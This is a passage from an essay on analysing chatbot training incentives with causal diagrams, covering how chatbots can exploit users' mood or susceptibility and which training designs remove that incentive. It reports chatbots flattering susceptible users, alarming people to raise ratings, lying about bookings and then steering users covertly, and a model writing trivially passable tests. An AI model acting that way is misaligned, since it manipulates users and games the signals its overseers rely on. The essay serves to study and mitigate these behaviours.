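Each C is the covariance of two indicators, and T is the average product of all three indicators' deviations from their means. The left-hand side is about 47 when s is 0.02 and about 7 when s is 0.10, so the analyst can use a third indicator to decide between the two accounts in the table. But s and 1 − s give the same value, so the data can separate users into two groups without showing which group to call "susceptible". The analyst therefore recovers the parameters only *up to relabelling*.

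"Generically" means that the result can fail for special values, for instance if an indicator is equally common in both groups. Having more observable numbers than unknowns does not guarantee recovery either. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Goodman, with a three-valued trait and four yes/no indicators, that has 14 unknowns and 15 observable numbers, yet infinitely many sets of values fit the same data. Their theorem guarantees generic recovery for a three-valued trait with five or more indicators.

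Mood can change from one message to the next, so it needs a different model. If users switch between calm and distressed at fixed rates, and each message gives a yes/no sign of the current mood, three consecutive messages are enough to identify the model, except in special cases. A chatbot that alarms some users and not others breaks the fixed-rate assumption, because the rates then depend on its replies.

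An analyst could also treat a probe, a decoder and a direct question as three indicators of whether the chatbot takes a user to be susceptible. If their mistakes were independent, the analyst could work out how reliable each method was without knowing the right answers. But all three depend on the same conversation, so their mistakes are probably related. The theorem behind this calculation also assumes that users fall into a known number of groups, but susceptibility may be a matter of degree.

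### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Intervening on a network's activations reveals more than observing them, but it may also fail to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to be searched exhaustively for explanations. One task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and each algorithm has its own intermediate variables. To test an algorithm, researchers take the internal value thought to represent one of its variables, insert it into a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm.

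Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. Both passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different mappings onto the neurons. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, first finding a part of the network that can do the task alone and then interpreting it. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Across many trained networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation under the second approach.

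The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. It fell when a network learned several tasks at once, though only up to four tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations than their size suggests. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

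In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that the problem gets worse when the mapping between network and algorithm can be complicated. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted mapping can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. They also tested small language models on completing sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". With flexible mappings, even untrained models that couldn't do the task matched the proposed algorithm in 100 per cent of tests.

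More encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and that their success roughly followed the model's ability. The flexible mappings also did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared when the researchers fitted them. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify a preference for linear mappings, but steering along a single direction is probably less exposed to the problem of flexible mappings than using a decoder that is itself a language model. With either method, analysts should check their results on users and topics that they didn't use to build it.

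An explanation may be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control behaviour. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions activate normally dormant pathways and so produce explanations that misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use such explanations to predict and control behaviour.

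This is a reasonable standard for incentive analysis, which asks how the reply would change if the user were different or if an outcome were certain. Two explanations that predict the same result for every such intervention are equivalent for this purpose, whatever they call the variables. But an analyst can only try some of the interventions. Suppose one explanation is that the chatbot flatters people it takes to be susceptible, and another is that it flatters people who mention a recent disappointment. Their predictions differ only when the trait and the cue occur separately, so before naming the node, the analyst should test a sceptical user who mentions a disappointment and a susceptible user who doesn't. If the second explanation is right, the developer can stop the flattery by hiding mentions of disappointment from the chatbot, but if the first is right, the chatbot may find other signs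 of the same trait.

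## What protects people when the diagram cannot be completed?

A developer who doesn't know which psychological variables a chatbot exploits can still change what information the chatbot gets about its users and which behavior training rewards. Some of these changes work only on variables the developer has named. Others block a path that many variables share, so they also work on variables nobody has thought of, but they tend to block useful information too.

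### Removing the gain from a named state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider parts of the world that a designer doesn't want an agent to use as a means to an end. They call such a part a *delicate state* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Even ranking the beliefs a recommender could give its users may be unethical, so Farquhar and colleagues remove the agent's incentive to change beliefs rather than try to reward the right ones.

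Their *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. The designer picks a default action, estimates how it would leave the delicate state, and scores every other action as if the state had that value:

score of an action = expected utility of the action, with the delicate state as the default action would have left it

This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, used here as a training target.

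In their example, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them.

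In case B, with mood as the delicate state and the plain opening as the default, the alarming opening's score falls from 0.84 to 0.74, the same as the plain one's. Frightening people no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either, so the choice between the two openings has to depend on some other consideration.

Removing the incentive protects people only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that an agent not trying to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on a simulated recommender in which users, by assumption, become more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommender build loyalty by serving people well. Over 100 runs, the objective slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing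 loyalty, and it added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people what they already liked.

The method also requires an estimate of what the delicate state would have been. The designer can calculate this in a simulation, but experiments with real people can't generally identify such effects beyond a single time step. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe. The designer can approximate the state by holding it at its starting value or assuming a rule for how it normally changes.

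### If the designer forgets mood

Suppose the designer of the chatbot in case B treats the user's beliefs about the symptom as delicate but doesn't think of mood. Suppose also that the alarming sentence frightens people through its tone, so both openings leave them with the same beliefs. Holding beliefs fixed then doesn't change the scores, and the alarming opening still gets 0.84. The objective counts this gain as if it came from better service.

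An incomplete list can even push the chatbot towards using the missing variable. Suppose a third opening, a false claim, earned 0.88 solely by changing what users believe. A chatbot with no safeguard would choose it. Once beliefs counted as delicate, the claim would score only 0.74, and alarming people would become the best option. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when a filter stopped their chatbot from lying about bookings and it began steering users more subtly.

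Adding susceptibility to the list wouldn't help in case A. The trait is the same whatever the chatbot replies, so holding it at its default value leaves every score unchanged. The chatbot would keep flattering users who show the cue, just as the ice-cream agent takes the short path when it sees that the path is empty.

A developer can correct a system's output to stop it from reacting to a named trait. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) found that adding one demographic fact to a prompt shifted a language model's recommendations towards what that group typically consumes. This shift was larger than the shifts caused by ordinary changes of wording. Reordering the recommendations reduced it by 62 per cent on average, with a modest loss on one measure of ranking quality and gains on others. However, the developer needs to know which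 groups to compare, and users of the dashboard by Chen and colleagues can likewise correct only the attributes it displays.

### Rewarding the approval of an uninfluenced user

A developer can avoid having to identify the state that the system influences by changing whose approval the system is rewarded for. For example, Everitt and colleagues redesign a recommender so that it is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues show that this design is a special case of their objective, with the user's preferences fixed at their starting value.

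In case B, we can take the original user to be one in the mood that a plain opening would have left, distressed with probability 0.2. A predictor of that user's approval scores both openings at 0.74, so changing the user's mood no longer brings any gain. The designer doesn't need a node called "mood" to get this result.

The difficulty is keeping the effects of influence out of the predictor. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if users saw it alone. That works if one post alarms users and the alarm makes them more likely to click another. In case B, however, the alarming sentence and the advice are in the same reply. People who rate that reply on its own have still read the sentence, so a predictor trained on their ratings would learn 0.84. The developer would have to collect ratings of the advice from people who hadn't read the alarming sentence,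 which requires suspecting that the sentence matters.

Case A is worse. If the predictor has learned to recognise susceptible users, it correctly predicts that they will approve of flattery. Flattering only those users scores 0.802 in both predicted and real approval, while honesty to everyone scores 0.790. Asking what the original user would approve of doesn't protect these users, because they were susceptible before the conversation began.

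A predictor with less information would protect people better. If it sees only the question and the reply, and is trained on data from a random mix of users, it gives every honest reply 0.790 and every flattering one 0.410. The chatbot then has no incentive to flatter anyone, even if it can tell who is susceptible.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe optimising a chatbot at Meta against predicted user reactions without trying to remove the chatbot's influence on those reactions. They trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a reply, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They used its predictions as one of three rewards for a Llama chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

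| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28 per cent increase means a rise from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave one when they say goodbye. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues break the results down by type of use, so the results don't show whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently.

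Meta's predictor was accurate, but about users who had already read the replies and reacted to them.

### Withholding what the chatbot can see

Everitt and colleagues also describe a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. If the university hides the school from the predictor, no path leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive on race disappears.

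The same change would work in case A. The only path from susceptibility to the reply runs through the personal details, so withholding them removes the response incentive. It also removes the incentive for loneliness, credulity and any other trait that reaches the chatbot only through those details, whether or not anyone has listed it.

Average approval would barely change, but approval among susceptible users would fall from 0.84 to 0.30 because they would now get honest opinions that most of them dislike. The change protects these users, but a developer who judged it by their ratings would conclude that it had hurt them.

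In practice, a trait usually reaches the chatbot by more than one route, including the wording of the question. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could tell users apart based on two exchanges, without background notes. A developer could have another model restate each message in neutral words, but that would also hide distress that a good reply should acknowledge.

Withholding details also protects susceptible users only while they are a minority. If half the users in case A were susceptible, flattering everyone would earn 0.65 and honesty would earn 0.55, so a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would flatter them all. Similarly, training with hidden user types made the model in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* more inclined to endorse users in general.

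Tests of chatbots with memory give some indication of how much withholding information about users can help. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions designed to reveal sycophancy, with and without stored memories about the user. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in every model, but the models still failed about 30 per cent of the time on average. Some of those failures may be replies that matched the memories by coincidence, since the model judging the replies was given the memories even when the chatbot wasn't.

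The form of the information seems to matter as well. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models given memories extracted from a conversation were on average 2.38 times as sycophantic on science questions as models given the chat history itself, and 1.55 times as sycophantic on moral questions. A developer might therefore reduce the problem by changing how a system stores what users say, without hiding all of it from the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally found more agreement with users when models had a memory profile, but Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it is bad at building profiles.

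All three papers measure sycophancy, not the targeting of susceptible people. Withholding a person's profile from an AI system may make it only slightly less persuasive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies find that personalisation makes AI systems about three percentage points more persuasive, while others find little or no effect.

How much users lose when personal details are withheld from a model depends on how much those details would improve its answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* points out that a model can adapt advice to a person's self-image and still offer constructive guidance. Withholding the details prevents this useful adaptation as well as flattery.

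### Taking the user's rating out of the reward

The developer can also close the route from the user's mind to the reward. In case B, the path from the reply through mood to the utility ends in the user's rating. If the developer replaces that rating with a score from a judge that sees only the question and the reply, neither this path nor any other path through the user's mind reaches the utility, so the developer doesn't need to know what is on those paths.

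This also removes the incentive for good influence, such as the clear explanation in case B. A judge who never hears from users may not notice which explanations work.

The chatbot now has an incentive to influence the judge, who may be a person with moods of their own. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses how a rater's temporary state can affect training. Raters' independent deviations average out, but a systematic shift can pass into the learned reward and change the odds of one reply over another by a factor of

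exp(Δr / λ)

Here Δr is the shift in the difference between the two replies' rewards, and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. With a shift of 0.1 and a λ of 0.05, the odds change by a factor of about 7.4. Nobody has measured how large the effect is in real systems. The effect would distort the chatbot's behaviour towards everyone, but the chatbot couldn't learn from raters' moods which individual users it could exploit.

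*Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares users' own feedback with the scores of a *preference model*, which rates replies during training, on replies that could disempower people, for instance by making a value judgement that someone should make themselves. The preference model sometimes ranked such a reply above a better one, but it didn't favour these replies as strongly as raw user feedback would suggest. The paper still warns that ordinary preference models may not reliably reduce the problem if their training data mostly reflect immediate satisfaction.

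A less drastic option is to keep the user's rating but collect it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on how well the user expects things to turn out, and that a chatbot can influence this expectation by exaggerating. In their method, a language model simulates the outcome of the user's decision, and the evaluator sees it before giving feedback. They trained one shopping assistant on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes, then tested both with 200 people.

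| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two assistants, although one left buyers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues needed outcomes that someone could check, such as whether a television had the resolution the buyer wanted, but they didn't need a variable for optimism or trust. In case A, a simulation might show a flattered user their business failing. In case B, the advice is sound after either opening, so a simulation would show the same outcome for both, and users might still be grateful to the chatbot that had frightened them.

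### Crediting one reply at a time

Replacing the user with a judge does not fully protect people in longer conversations. If training credits a reply with the judge's later scores, the chatbot can raise those scores by putting users in a mood to ask easier questions.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) close this gap by crediting each action only with its own reward. To keep the system from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action looks for the future, without seeing the outcome. They prove from the causal influence diagram that the agent then has no control incentive on any later state or reward. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

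The proof covers every psychological state that a reply could exploit later, whether or not anyone has named it. It doesn't cover the state in which someone judges the present reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single step. If the rating still comes from the user, the alarming opening in case B therefore gets as high a rating as before. The agent also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

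### A diagram with an unlabelled human state

These results suggest a way to draw a diagram without a complete theory of human psychology. The designer adds one node for the user's state before the reply and another for the state after it, both labelled "human state", and then draws every plausible arrow. Arrows run from the earlier state to everything the user writes, the rating and the later state. Another runs from the reply to the later state, and others run from the later state to the next message and the rating.

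One objection is that such a diagram flags everything. Any chatbot that learns from its users' ratings will show both kinds of incentive, whether it frightens people or explains things well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a similar problem with a criterion by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user might come to have. Doing nothing always passes, so the criterion would often recommend it.

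But the cautious diagram doesn't flag every design equally. The table applies it to a conversation with several replies. The judge sees only the conversation up to the reply being scored, and not the personal details.

| Training set-up | Can it pay to react to the user's earlier state? | Can it pay to change the user's later state? |
|---|---|---|
| User's ratings, personal details visible | Yes, through messages and details | Yes |
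| User's ratings, details withheld | Yes, through messages | Yes |
| Judge's scores, credited across the conversation | Yes, through messages | Yes, through the user's next messages |
| Judge's scores, each reply credited only with its own | Yes, through messages | No |

The "no" in the last row doesn't depend on what the human state contains. A designer who later discovers a new psychological variable doesn't have to repeat the analysis unless the variable has arrows that the unlabelled nodes lacked. A "yes" is less informative, and the designer then has to name variables and measure their effects.

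The designer could also treat the entire human state as delicate. In case B, the alarming opening and the clear explanation would then both score 0.74, so training would not favor the explanation. Kanwal and Tran object to such neutrality on principle, because they regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and often good. They propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and on how much conflict it may create between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values. They offer these limits as a starting point for further work. Applying them would require estimates of the states that the unlabelled node leaves unspecified.

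The cautious diagram can still be wrong about the training process. For example, a developer might let the judge read the user's next message because it shows whether the answer helped. This would add an arrow from the later human state to the score, and the chatbot could again raise its score by changing how the user feels.
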